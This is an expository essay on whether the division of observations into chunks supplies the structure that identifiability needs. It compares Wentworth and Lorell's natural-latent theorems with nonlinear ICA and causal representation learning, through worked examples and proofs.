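# Whether a given factorization of observables already contains the structure that identifiability requires

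## Hidden variables, divided observations and the question at issue

A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved variable in a model. For example, a physician may explain a fever, a cough and a rash by one infection, and a physicist may explain many readings by one temperature. Two models can predict the same observations equally well but contain different latents. Whether the observations favour one set of latents over another is an old problem in statistics, called identifiability.

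Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to recover the causes behind raw data such as images. Its theorists have proved that the distribution of the data is not enough for this, so they add further information. The theory of natural latents, developed by the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, includes a more encouraging theorem. It shows that, under stated conditions, two agents who make the same predictions must share a latent up to relabelling. But the theorem assumes that the observations are already divided into parts, and this division may contain the kind of information that causal representation learning has to add.

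### A coin of unknown bias

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a coin example that illustrates most of the concepts needed here. Carol has a coin whose bias, its chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1000 times, then another 1000 times. The two batches of flips, X1 and X2, are random variables, which are functions that assign a value to every way the world might turn out. The batches are observables, the variables whose distribution Carol predicts, and the bias is a latent.

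The entropy of a variable Y, H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), measures uncertainty about Y in bits. It is one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain outcome. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. It is zero exactly when Y is a function of Z. The mutual information, I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y.

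Let Y be the side that came up more often in the first batch. Before looking at any flips, Carol has about one bit of uncertainty about Y. If she looks only at the second batch, she has 0.058 bits left, by Wentworth and Lorell's calculation, so the second batch carries about 0.94 bits of information about Y. The remaining uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that 1000 flips do not show which way they are biased.

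The batches are therefore dependent. But suppose someone tells Carol the bias. Now the first batch has nothing more to teach her about the second, and for every value θ of the bias

P(x1, x2 | θ) = P(x1 | θ) · P(x2 | θ).

This is conditional independence. A latent is a mediator if the parts of an observation are independent given its value. It is a redund if it can be computed exactly from each part alone. Carol can estimate the bias well from either batch alone, so the bias is approximately a redund. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund over the same parts, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

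Many different latents can be defined over the same observation. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a blog post in the same line of work, any conditional distribution P(Λ|X) defines a latent Λ over the observation X. Λ need not be a physical quantity or be useful. Carol could take the bias as her latent, or the bias together with tomorrow's weather, or the seventh flip. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, describes the world as having one fixed distribution over X, to which different agents attach different latents.

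### What identifiability claims

In the textbook definition, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, a model with parameters θ is identifiable if P_θ1 = P_θ2 implies θ1 = θ2, meaning that different parameter settings always give different distributions over the observables. Identifiability is a property of the family of models, so a better estimation method or a larger sample cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

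A model of a coin whose only parameter is the probability of heads is identifiable, since infinitely many flips would reveal that probability. Suppose instead that a computer program draws a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" whenever z is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A program with μ = 1 and σ = 1 prints heads about 84% of the time, and so does one with μ = 2 and σ = 2. No amount of output could be used to distinguish the two programs, so the pair (μ, σ) is not identifiable, although the ratio is.

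This definition concerns parameters, and Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that it is a slight abuse of terminology to speak of identifying the latents themselves. When the data are noisy, even someone who knows the parameters exactly cannot tell which value the latent took on a given occasion. (Carol cannot learn the bias exactly from 1000 flips.) Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) define identifiability for latents in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*. They take two models with the same distribution over observations and consider the transformations that carry the latent of one to the latent of the other. If the only such transformation is the identity, the model is strongly identifiable. Usually there are others, and the latents are then identifiable only up to those transformations.

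Two latents are the same "up to relabelling" if an invertible function turns the values of one into the values of the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each determines the other, so they contain the same information. Suppose Alice's latent is the bias of the coin, and Bob's is the bias together with the result of an unrelated coin flip. Their predictions about the batches agree perfectly, but their latents are different because Bob cannot compute his from Alice's, even though she can compute hers from his.

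The value of an identifiability theorem depends heavily on how much relabelling it allows. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) write that causal representation learning commonly aims for learned latents that match the true ones one by one, except that their order and individual scales may differ. They also describe a weaker standard, block identifiability, which they say is often more realistic. Under this standard, the latents fall into groups, and the method recovers each group only as a whole, up to an invertible function that may mix its members.

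The theory of natural latents uses this weaker standard, treating the entire latent as a single block. The blog post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of a gas near equilibrium. By the ideal gas law, any two of temperature, pressure and number density (molecules per unit volume) determine the third. Temperature and pressure together therefore contain the same information as pressure and density, and the theory counts the two pairs as one latent. This is enough for checking whether two agents have the same information about the gas, but not for identifying temperature in particular and intervening on it. Xi and Bloem-Reddy make the general point that the remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given task if the task gives the same output under every model that fits the observations.

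An identifiability claim is relative to a class of models and a set of allowed relabellings. Identifiability is easier to obtain when the class is narrower. In the theory of natural latents, the class consists of latents that are natural over particular parts of the observation, so defining the class requires specifying those parts first.

### What a division into chunks is, and three things it is not

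Let X be the whole observation. A division into chunks is a choice of functions f1, …, fn of X, with chunks X1 = f1(X), …, Xn = fn(X). The only requirement is that the chunks together determine X, meaning that no two possible values of X agree on every chunk. For example, Carol's 2000 flips can be divided into two batches, into the odd-numbered and the even-numbered flips, or into 2000 single flips. X does not have to be everything the agents observe. Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about the rest of the world, as long as they agree on the distribution of X. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the chunks as separated in space or time, though the mathematics does not require it.

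The definition also admits divisions that look less like cutting a thing into pieces. Suppose two clerks record the result of one fair coin flip, and their records agree nine times in ten, whichever result the first clerk records. The obvious chunks are the two clerks' records, which share about 0.53 bits of information. Another choice of chunks is the first clerk's record and whether the two records agree. Both records can be reconstructed from these chunks, so this is a division of the same X, with the same distribution, but the chunks share no information. Renaming the values inside one clerk's record, say from heads and tails to 1 and 0, is a recoding within chunks and does not change how much information they share. Replacing the two records with one record and whether they agree is a recoding across chunks, because it mixes the values of both.

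A "factorization of observables" here is a division of them into variables, which implies nothing about the variables' probabilities. It is different from a factorized probability distribution. A distribution factorizes over some variables if the joint probability is the product of the separate ones, P(x1, x2) = P(x1)P(x2). The distribution of the clerks' records factorizes over one division but not the other. The mediation condition is also a factorization of a distribution, of P(X1, X2, Λ) into P(Λ)P(X1|Λ)P(X2|Λ), and writing it down requires first choosing X1 and X2.

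Independent coordinates are a related source of trouble. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) represents the space of possible worlds as a product of several factors and considers the distributions under which each coordinate is independent of the rest. The observation is a function of these coordinates, so the coordinates themselves need not be observable. Chunks, by contrast, are observable by definition and normally dependent. If the chunks are independent, a constant latent already satisfies both conditions for a natural latent, which leaves nothing interesting to find.

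A division only lists variables, while a causal graph also has arrows between them that represent direct causal influence, and it can be used to predict the effects of interventions. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Knocking out gene A reduces the trait and knocking out gene B has no effect on it, a difference that can't be inferred from the correlations.

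Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions and proofs as diagrams with arrows, which are easy to misread as causal. They explain that the diagrams express properties of an existing distribution. Arrows from Λ to X1 and X2 mean that the chunks are independent given Λ, not that Λ causes them. A causal reading would also run into a technical difficulty, because a redund is a deterministic function of each chunk. Garrabrant and colleagues show that when some variables are deterministic functions of others, there is generally no causal graph that captures exactly the independences in the distribution.

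### Translation and true causes

The two research programmes study identifiability for different purposes. Wentworth and Lorell start from a worry they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that theories can agree on every testable prediction and differ entirely in their internal structure. They ask when concepts nevertheless translate between people of different cultures, between humans and AI, or from an old scientific theory to its successor, as Newtonian gravity survives inside general relativity. In their set-up, neither Alice nor Bob has the correct latents, and they ask whether Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

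Causal representation learning assumes that a correct representation exists. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) describes the goal as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations, such as the objects in a scene from the pixels of a photograph. In the usual formal model, the true latent variables influence one another through a causal graph, and an unknown function mixes them into the data. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) counts a representation as identifiable when the observed distribution determines both the model's parameters and the causal relations among the latents, up to unavoidable ambiguities.

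Although these aims differ, results in one field bear on the other because both aims require ruling out a rival model with the same predictions and different latents. If two such models remain, Alice may be unable to translate and the causal researcher cannot tell which model is true. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) summarises a proof that such rivals always exist when one has only the distribution of the data and no further assumptions. A uniqueness theorem for latents must therefore rely on further assumptions or on information beyond that distribution.

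### Four questions about the division

The division of the observables is the most obvious place where the structure could enter. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish raw data from data that already come as meaningful variables, and remark that the choice of which variables to measure encodes a significant amount of prior knowledge. On this view, an agent who receives X1 and X2 instead of an undivided X has already received some of the answer. This leads to the objection that the structure identifiability requires is a hidden assumption of natural latents.

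Wentworth and Lorell state openly that they assume the agents can agree on "*some* way to break up X", and they introduce the sentence with "Crucially". A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that we choose to look at fur, bark and genome only because we already know about dogs, and the reply conceded that this choice is "a separate degree of freedom which has to be handled somehow". The dispute is over how much the assumption contributes and whether one is entitled to make it. It involves four questions, which can have different answers.

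1. Is the division the same kind of side information that causal representation learning adds? Side information here means whatever one supplies beyond the distribution of the undivided X that narrows the possible latents. Causal researchers supply such things as a label for each data point, or several views of the same scene. Two chunks look rather like two views, but a resemblance in notation may not go very deep.

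2. How much of the answer does the choice of division decide? If nearly every reasonable division led to the same latent, the assumption would be cheap. Carol's coin already gives some reason for caution: with two batches of 1000 flips the bias is a good approximate natural latent, while *Natural Latents: The Math* notes that two single flips have no good one at all.

3. Is there independent warrant for one division over the others? An assumption can do a great deal of work and still be legitimate. An experimenter who knows which data came from which laboratory is using side information, and nobody accuses her of cheating. Physics, the data themselves or the purposes of the agent might justify a division in a similar way, without appeal to the latent it is supposed to deliver.

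4. Would different agents share the division? The theorem needs Alice and Bob to use the same chunks. A division could be well justified for Alice, given her senses and her purposes, and be of no use to Bob, who has others.

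## What the natural-latent theorem proves and where it uses the division

A mediator makes the chunks of an observation independent. For two chunks X1 and X2, a latent M is a mediator when

I(X1;X2|M) = 0.

This conditional mutual information is the average number of bits that the chunks still share for someone who knows M. A latent R is a redund over the chunks if there are functions f1 and f2 such that, with probability 1,

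R = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

Equivalently, H(R|X1) = 0 and H(R|X2) = 0. Both definitions refer to X1 and X2 separately, so neither makes sense for an undivided X.

Carol's coin satisfies these conditions only approximately, but two copies of the same newspaper can satisfy them exactly. Suppose X consists of two copies of the issue from a random day, each with its own random serial number, and each copy is one chunk. Anyone can read the issue off either copy, so the issue is a redund. The serial numbers are independent, so someone who already knows the issue learns nothing about one copy from the other. The issue is therefore also a mediator, which makes it a natural latent.

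### Every mediator determines every redund

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if M is a mediator and R is a redund over the same chunks, then R is a function of M. They prove it with diagrams. For discrete variables, the exact case also has a short elementary proof.

1. Since R is a redund, f1(X1) and f2(X2) are equal with probability 1, and both equal R. (Uses the division.)
2. Since M is a mediator, X1 and X2 are independent given M = m. (Uses the division.)
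3. A function of X1 alone and a function of X2 alone are then also independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent given m. (Uses the division.)
4. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are the same variable, R. So R is independent of itself given m, which means that P(r|m) = P(r|m) · P(r|m) for every value r.
5. A number that equals its own square is 0 or 1. Given m, therefore, R has one particular value with certainty.
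6. This holds for every m, so R is a function of M.

Line 3 is the main step of the proof, and it depends on f1 being a function of only one chunk and f2 of only the other. The chunks no longer appear in the conclusion in line 6, so it is easy to quote the theorem as if it were about X alone.

The theorem would be false without a division. If X is a single chunk, it has nothing to be independent of, so every latent counts as a mediator, even a constant, and every function of X counts as a redund. The theorem would then imply that a constant determines every function of X. Two chunks are enough to avoid this, and the proof needs only two even when there are more.

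A natural latent N over X1 and X2 is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in both roles.

- Every mediator determines N, because N is a redund. N is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other one contains all its information.
- N determines every redund, because N is a mediator. N is the largest redund.
- If N′ is also natural over X1 and X2, then N and N′ determine each other. They are the same latent up to relabelling.

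In the newspaper example, the issue together with the day's weather is a larger mediator, and the month of the issue is a smaller redund. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, not a theorem, for why different minds might arrive at the same concept. A system that has to predict one chunk from another through a narrow channel has reason to represent the smallest mediator, and a system that has to cope with losing some of its inputs has reason to track the largest redund.

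### What Alice can guarantee

Alice knows only that Bob's predictions about X agree with hers and that his latent mediates over X1 and X2. She wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of his. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if her latent is a mediator, she has this guarantee exactly when it is also a redund, and hence natural.

Suppose first that her latent is natural. Then f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1 under her distribution. Bob has the same distribution over X, so the equation also holds with probability 1 under his. This is the only step that needs their agreement about predictions. His latent is a mediator, so it determines hers.

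For the converse, suppose that Alice has the guarantee. Bob can choose X1 itself as his latent. Given X1, X1 is constant and therefore independent of X2, so it mediates between X1 and X2. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could equally have chosen X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2, which makes it a redund.

In the converse, the chunks thus also serve as alternative latents. In the newspaper example, Bob might take the whole first copy, including its serial number, as his latent. He might instead take the second, so Alice can be sure of translating only what she could read from each copy on its own.

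The premise that Alice's latent mediates is needed to exclude a constant latent, which has the guarantee because it is a function of anything Bob could choose, but explains nothing. With three or more chunks, conditioning on X1 alone generally doesn't make the others independent, though conditioning on all the chunks but one always does. The same argument then shows only a weaker form of redundancy, in which Alice's latent is computable from any collection that leaves out one chunk.

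### Why "conditionally independent chunks" is not the assumption

However X is divided, some latent makes the chunks conditionally independent. With two chunks, X1 is itself such a latent, because X1 and X2 are independent given X1. Describing the theory as assuming a division into conditionally independent chunks therefore cannot distinguish a good division from a bad one until the latent is specified.

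The two substantive assumptions are that both agents' latents mediate over the same chunks and that a natural latent exists over those chunks. Agreement about predictions, by contrast, does not involve the division, because two agents who agree on the distribution of X also agree on the distribution of the chunks under every division of X.

Bob can always make his latent a mediator by adding X1 to it. Translation is then trivial, because he can compute Alice's latent from the stored observation. The mediation assumption is more demanding when Bob has a compressed model, as any practical agent must. If his compressed latent mediates only between other chunks, the theorem does not guarantee translation, and those chunks may have a different natural latent or none.

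Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should search for parts of the world that have natural latents and name those latents. Each agent still has to work out which latent each word stands for and which parts that latent belongs to. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists once the agents have settled on the parts, but it gives no procedure for choosing them.

### When a natural latent exists

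Wentworth and Lorell give an exact condition for two chunks, X1 and X2, to have a natural latent. There must be functions f1 and f2 such that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1, and the chunks must be independent given that shared value, which is then the natural latent. The condition is easy to see in a table of joint probabilities. Here X1 can be a, b or c, and X2 can be p, q or r.

| | p | q | r |
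|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| b | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Either chunk reveals which of the table's two blocks has occurred, and the chunks are independent within each block, so the block is a natural latent that carries one bit of information. This result depends on the zeros in the table. If the combination of a and r had even a tiny probability, the shared value would have to be the same for a as for r, and so the same in both blocks. Only a constant would then satisfy the redundancy condition, and a constant does not explain why the chunks are dependent.

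Information theorists studied both halves of this condition long before the theory of natural latents. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), a blog post, makes the connection. The Gács–Körner common information, from 1973, is the entropy of the largest variable that one can compute from each chunk alone. In the newer terms, it is the size of the largest redund. The Wyner common information, from 1975, is the smallest value of I(M;X1,X2) for any mediator M. It measures how much information a full explanation of the dependence must contain. The mutual information always lies between them:

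Gács–Körner ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ Wyner.

The Gács–Körner quantity, the mutual information and the Wyner quantity are equal exactly when a natural latent exists. If N is natural, it is a redund, so the Gács–Körner quantity is at least H(N). It is also a mediator, so the Wyner quantity is at most H(N). Since the Gács–Körner quantity is at most the mutual information, which is at most the Wyner quantity, all three equal H(N). Conversely, let G be the largest redund. Since G is a function of each chunk, I(X1;X2) = H(G) + I(X1;X2|G). If H(G) equals the mutual information, the last term is zero, so G is a mediator and hence natural.

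The three quantities differ widely for the two clerks, whose records of a fair coin flip agree nine times in ten. All four combinations of records are possible, so only a constant can be determined with certainty from each record alone. The largest redund is therefore a constant, and the Gács–Körner quantity is zero. The records still share 0.531 bits of mutual information. The simplest mediator is a hidden fair bit that each clerk independently miscopies about 5.3% of the time, and it carries 0.873 bits about the records.

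Exact natural latents are very rare. In one example from *Two Classical Answers*, two bits are identical except that, with probability 0.01, an independent fair bit replaces the second. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner quantity falls from 1 to 0. Two normally distributed variables with a correlation strictly between 0 and 1 never have an exact natural latent. Noise that stays inside a block, like the newspapers' serial numbers, doesn't affect the latent, but any amount of noise that connects the blocks destroys it. Applications to real observations therefore depend on the approximate version of the theorem.

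### Carol's coin with the errors included

For two chunks, the approximate theorem is an inequality:

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).

The terms on the right are the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. They are all zero in the exact case, which makes R a function of M. The inequality follows from two simpler ones:

H(R|M) ≤ I(R;X1|M) + H(R|X1)

I(R;X1|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X2).

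The upper line comes from splitting the uncertainty about R that remains after learning M into the part X1 would remove and the part it would leave. The lower line limits how much X1 can add about R once M is known. X1 can add information about R only by adding information about X2, except for whatever part of R is missing from X2, and M already accounts for most of the information X1 has about X2. Both lines use the division of the observables into X1 and X2.

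In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, X1 and X2 are Carol's two batches of 1000 flips, M is the bias, and R is the side that came up more often in the first batch, which they call its median. Given the bias, the batches are exactly independent, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines R, so H(R|X1) = 0. The only error is the uncertainty about R that remains given the second batch, H(R|X2) = 0.058 bits. As a rough check, Wentworth and Lorell note that 1000 flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the coins Carol might have are within that distance of fair.

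Their general theorem uses a single figure for both redundancy errors, so it counts the 0.058 twice and gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. They leave the improvement to 0.058 as an exercise, but it follows directly from the inequality above. The true value of H(R|M) is about 0.041 bits, by a normal approximation. The second batch predicts the first batch's median slightly less well than the bias does, because it has its own sampling noise.

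The median is a very coarse summary, and the bias itself behaves differently. A continuous latent can't be computed exactly from a finite batch, so the usual measure of its redundancy error is I(M;X2|X1), the information the second batch adds about the latent once the first is known. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), a sequel to *Two Classical Answers*, points out that this error is about half a bit for a coin or die of unknown bias, however long the two runs are. A second run of equal length doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information. Carol's two batches together carry roughly 4.9 bits about the bias, so either batch alone lacks about a tenth of this information. Longer runs reduce that share slowly, because each doubling of the data adds only half a bit to the total.

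### How small both errors can be

The half bit is an instance of a general trade-off. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives an identity that holds for any latent Λ over any two chunks:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ).

The left side is the total redundancy error. The terms on the right are the information in the latent beyond what the chunks share, and the mediation error. For an exact mediator, the mediation error is zero, and the total redundancy error is at least the Wyner quantity minus the mutual information. Any exact mediator of the clerks' records therefore has a total redundancy error of at least 0.873 − 0.531, or about 0.34 bits.

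The post derives the full trade-off between mediation error and redundancy error for two normally distributed chunks. At a correlation of 0.8, the chunks share about 0.74 bits, and an exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least 0.42 bits for each chunk. Allowing a mediation error of 0.05 bits lowers that minimum to about 0.26 bits. The largest of the errors can be made no smaller than about 0.16 bits. This last minimum rises to about 0.21 bits as the correlation approaches 1, but is zero when the chunks are identical.

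The post describes near-perfect agreement as the case where requiring a fully shared concept leads to the largest minimum error. This is right in absolute terms, but the amount of information the chunks share also matters. At a correlation of 0.99 they share about 2.8 bits, and this amount grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, while the minimum error stays near a fifth of a bit. Highly correlated chunks can therefore have a latent that is natural for most purposes. When the chunks are weakly correlated, the errors are comparable to the total information they share.

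### When the predictions differ slightly

The approximate theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about X. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to relax that assumption too, but found a counterexample, which they published in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

Let X1 be a million-bit message sent through a channel and X2 the message that comes out. Alice is almost sure the channel copies perfectly, but assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output being random and unrelated to the input. Bob is almost sure the output is random, and assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to perfect copying. For Alice, the message is a natural latent with errors of around a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent with errors just as small. Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about X, while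 Bob's contains none.

Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by about 50 bits of KL divergence. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, under P, of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), the number of bits of evidence that an observation provides for P against Q. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, and a longer message can make the contrast arbitrarily large. Alice and Bob have the same chunks throughout. The argument fails where it assumes that f1(X1) = f2(X2) also holds under Bob's distribution, because the equation is nearly certain under Alice's distribution but nearly impossible under his.

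Several readers of the post doubted that this is a defect. One argued that a short paper reporting one decisive experiment can rightly change how a neuroscientist divides up the brain, so a small update should sometimes change the latents drastically. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep two separate hypotheses about the channel, each with its own latent. The post concedes that the two distributions are intuitively very different. Fifty bits amount to odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, and a single transmission would show who was right. The counterexample shows that a KL divergence that is small relative to the size of the system is a poor guarantee of shared latents, but it is weaker evidence about agents who have learned from much the same data.

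One commenter wrote that the chunks in the division are "out there in the world" and are therefore the part of a latent's definition that two agents can most easily hope to share. In the counterexample, the agents do share the chunks, but sharing them is not enough.

The post also offers a partial repair, which is to construct a latent by resampling, or redrawing each chunk at random given the others. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but what each value implies about X differs by only about 100 bits on average. A July 2024 addition proves a general bound of this kind, but the bound weakens as the number of chunks grows, and the post calls it mediocre.

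### Removing noise from a latent

Suppose Alice's latent is the newspaper's issue together with the result of a private coin flip. This latent still mediates between the copies, and once she has seen one copy, the other tells her nothing more about it. But neither copy contains the coin flip, so she cannot compute the latent from either one, and Bob cannot compute it from his own latent. Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents that may contain such noise "stochastic", and those that satisfy the stricter condition H(Λ|Xj) = 0 "deterministic". The theorem uses the stricter condition.

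When a stochastic natural latent is exact, one can always remove the noise, because the joint distribution must have the block structure described above and the block is a deterministic natural latent. It took more than a year to settle whether this also works in the approximate case. The question matters in practice because stochastic natural latents are easier to find. As *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) explains, one can search a dataset for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

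That post announced a proof in August 2025 and predicted that almost all later work on natural latents would build on the result. The proof relied on another post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), which replaces a latent Λ with a random draw from P(Λ|X2). By construction, X1 adds nothing about the new latent once X2 is known, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. The second post argued that the error on the other condition, measured by KL divergence, could grow at most ninefold.

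Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found counterexamples to the original proof, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the counterexamples until the error could grow without limit. The proof had scaled all the errors down and then replaced the KL divergence with a squared distance between distributions. That replacement is valid only when the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1. Scaling down shrinks the probabilities as well as the difference between them, so the ratio need not approach 1.

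Parts of the argument remain valid. Lorell proved that imposing the two redundancy conditions in succession gives a KL divergence from the original distribution no greater than the sum of the divergences from imposing each one separately. The full resampling claim also holds, with a factor of 5, for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each distribution with the average of the two. Neither result settled the original question about noise, but Harwood and Gillen's searches suggested that the answer was yes. For pairs of binary chunks, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

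Lorell announced a proof in August 2026, in *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. He had spent about a month using language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two chunks with finitely many values, the theorem states that if some latent has mediation and redundancy errors that sum to ε, then some deterministic function of the chunks has errors that sum to at most Cε, where C is a fixed number. The original proof gave C = 1771. Contributors reduced this to 698 and then to 96, and one of them showed that C must be at least 1.948. Another Lean proof extends the result to any number of chunks, with a bound that depends on that number.

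The constant C is the same for every pair of finite chunks, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one division over another. Its usefulness in practice depends on how much further C can be reduced. If a noisy latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below one bit, which is little use for a concept that carries only a few bits. A constant near 2 would lower that bound to about 0.02 bits.

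The theorem cannot be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent whose mediation error is no larger than the stochastic one's and whose redundancy error is larger by at most a constant factor. The AI model Claude Opus 5 supplied a counterexample, which applies to the two clerks. The stochastic latent equals the first clerk's record one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99% of the 0.531 bits that the records share, and its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. A constant latent does not qualify because its mediation error is slightly larger. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as large as the stochastic latent's, and making the stochastic latent blank more often raises that ratio without limit.

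## Why causal representation learning needs more than the distribution

Two people talk at the same time in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a mixture of both voices, and a listener wants to recover the separate voices from the recordings alone. This is the standard example in independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method from which much of causal representation learning descends. ICA assumes that the latents s1, …, sn (here, the voices) are independent and that an unknown invertible function f mixes them into the data, x = f(s). When f is linear and the latents are not normally distributed, the data determine the latents up to order and scale. But the process that turns objects in a scene into the pixels of a photograph is far from linear.

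Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that this guarantee disappears when f can be any smooth invertible function. They used a construction that goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois and turns almost any data into independent variables. For two recordings it is

y1 = F(x1), y2 = F(x2 | x1).

Here y1 is the percentile of the first microphone's reading among all its readings, and y2 is the percentile of the second microphone's reading among the occasions when the first microphone's reading was x1. This second percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x1 was, so y1 and y2 are independent, and together they determine both recordings. The pair therefore meets every assumption of nonlinear ICA, although y1 is only the first recording on a new scale and still contains both voices. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized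 Contrastive Learning*, call this absurd, since any observed variable could then pass as one of the independent components. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that the order of the variables is arbitrary, and that starting from the second microphone gives a different solution. One could also start from a function of both recordings, such as their difference.

### A second latent that fits equally well

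The Darmois construction computes wrong latents from the data, while Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, start from the true latents and mix them. They call a representation disentangled if changing one true factor, such as the position of an object, changes only one coordinate of the representation. They prove that whenever two or more latents z1, …, zd are independent and have a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions T such that T(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of T(z) depends on every coordinate of z. The proof builds T in four steps.

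1. Replace each latent by its percentile. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The results are independent standard normal variables.
3. Rotate the resulting point about the origin. Independent standard normals have the same distribution in every direction, so a rotation does not change it. Choose a rotation that mixes all the old coordinates into each new one.
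4. Undo step 2, then undo step 1.

Suppose the latents are the brightness of a lamp and the horizontal position of a ball, both uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is 45 degrees. T maps a brightness of 0.5 and a position of 0.9 to the pair (0.18, 0.82). If the lamp brightens to 0.6 and the ball stays where it is, the pair becomes (0.23, 0.86). Both new coordinates change, although only the brightness of the lamp did.

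If Alice's model draws z and applies f to produce an image, Bob's can draw T(z), apply the inverse of T, and then apply f, producing the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that separates Alice's factors mixes Bob's, and we cannot tell from the images whose factors are the real ones. In their later commentary, Locatello and colleagues stress that this remains true even with infinitely many images.

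The theorem is closely related to Darmois's construction, since both begin by turning variables into percentiles. Locatello and his co-authors acknowledge the earlier results on nonlinear ICA and describe the complete entanglement of the two latents as new. Their proof covers only independent latents, though they expect it to extend to dependent ones. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves more broadly that no model with an unrestricted mixing function is identifiable if its latents have a single fixed distribution.

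These theorems are about coordinates. T is invertible, so z and T(z) as wholes contain the same information, and they would count as one latent under the theory of natural latents. The difficulty arises when an agent keeps only part of z or T(z). If Alice's latent is the brightness z1 and Bob's is the first coordinate of T(z), neither can compute the other's latent from their own. Both latents are functions of the image and uniform between 0 and 1, so the distribution of images gives no reason to prefer either.

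### Why an undivided observation has no preferred coordinates

These constructions rely on a basic fact of measure theory about continuous distributions, meaning those in which every single outcome has probability zero. Given any two continuous distributions over real-valued data, we can pair the outcomes of the first with those of the second, leaving out at most a set of probability zero, so that matching sets of outcomes have equal probability. In this sense, a continuous distribution over photographs with a million pixels has the same structure as a uniform draw from the interval between 0 and 1.

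The binary digits of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are independent fair coin flips. The odd-numbered digits form one new number, and the even-numbered digits form another. These two numbers are independent and uniform, and together they determine the original. Splitting the digits into three groups instead gives three independent numbers, so the distribution does not determine even the number of coordinates.

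Dealing out digits is very discontinuous, and causal researchers usually allow only smooth functions, which preserve the number of coordinates but don't single out a particular set of them. For well-behaved densities, steps 1 and 2 of the 2019 proof are smooth, and they map any independent latents, whatever they stand for, to the same normal distribution, which rotation leaves unchanged.

A symmetry argument makes the point in general. If a procedure receives only the distribution of an undivided X, it must return the same coordinates after any renaming of X's outcomes that preserves the distribution, because its input is unchanged. But if those coordinates described real features of the outcomes, they should have changed to match the new names. The procedure can therefore consistently return only features that no such renaming changes, and for a continuous distribution the only such features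 are constants.

A model that allows every smooth invertible f makes no use of a photograph's division into pixels, because f can absorb any smooth scrambling of the pixel values. The model therefore treats the image as one undivided observation.

### Eight states and 840 descriptions

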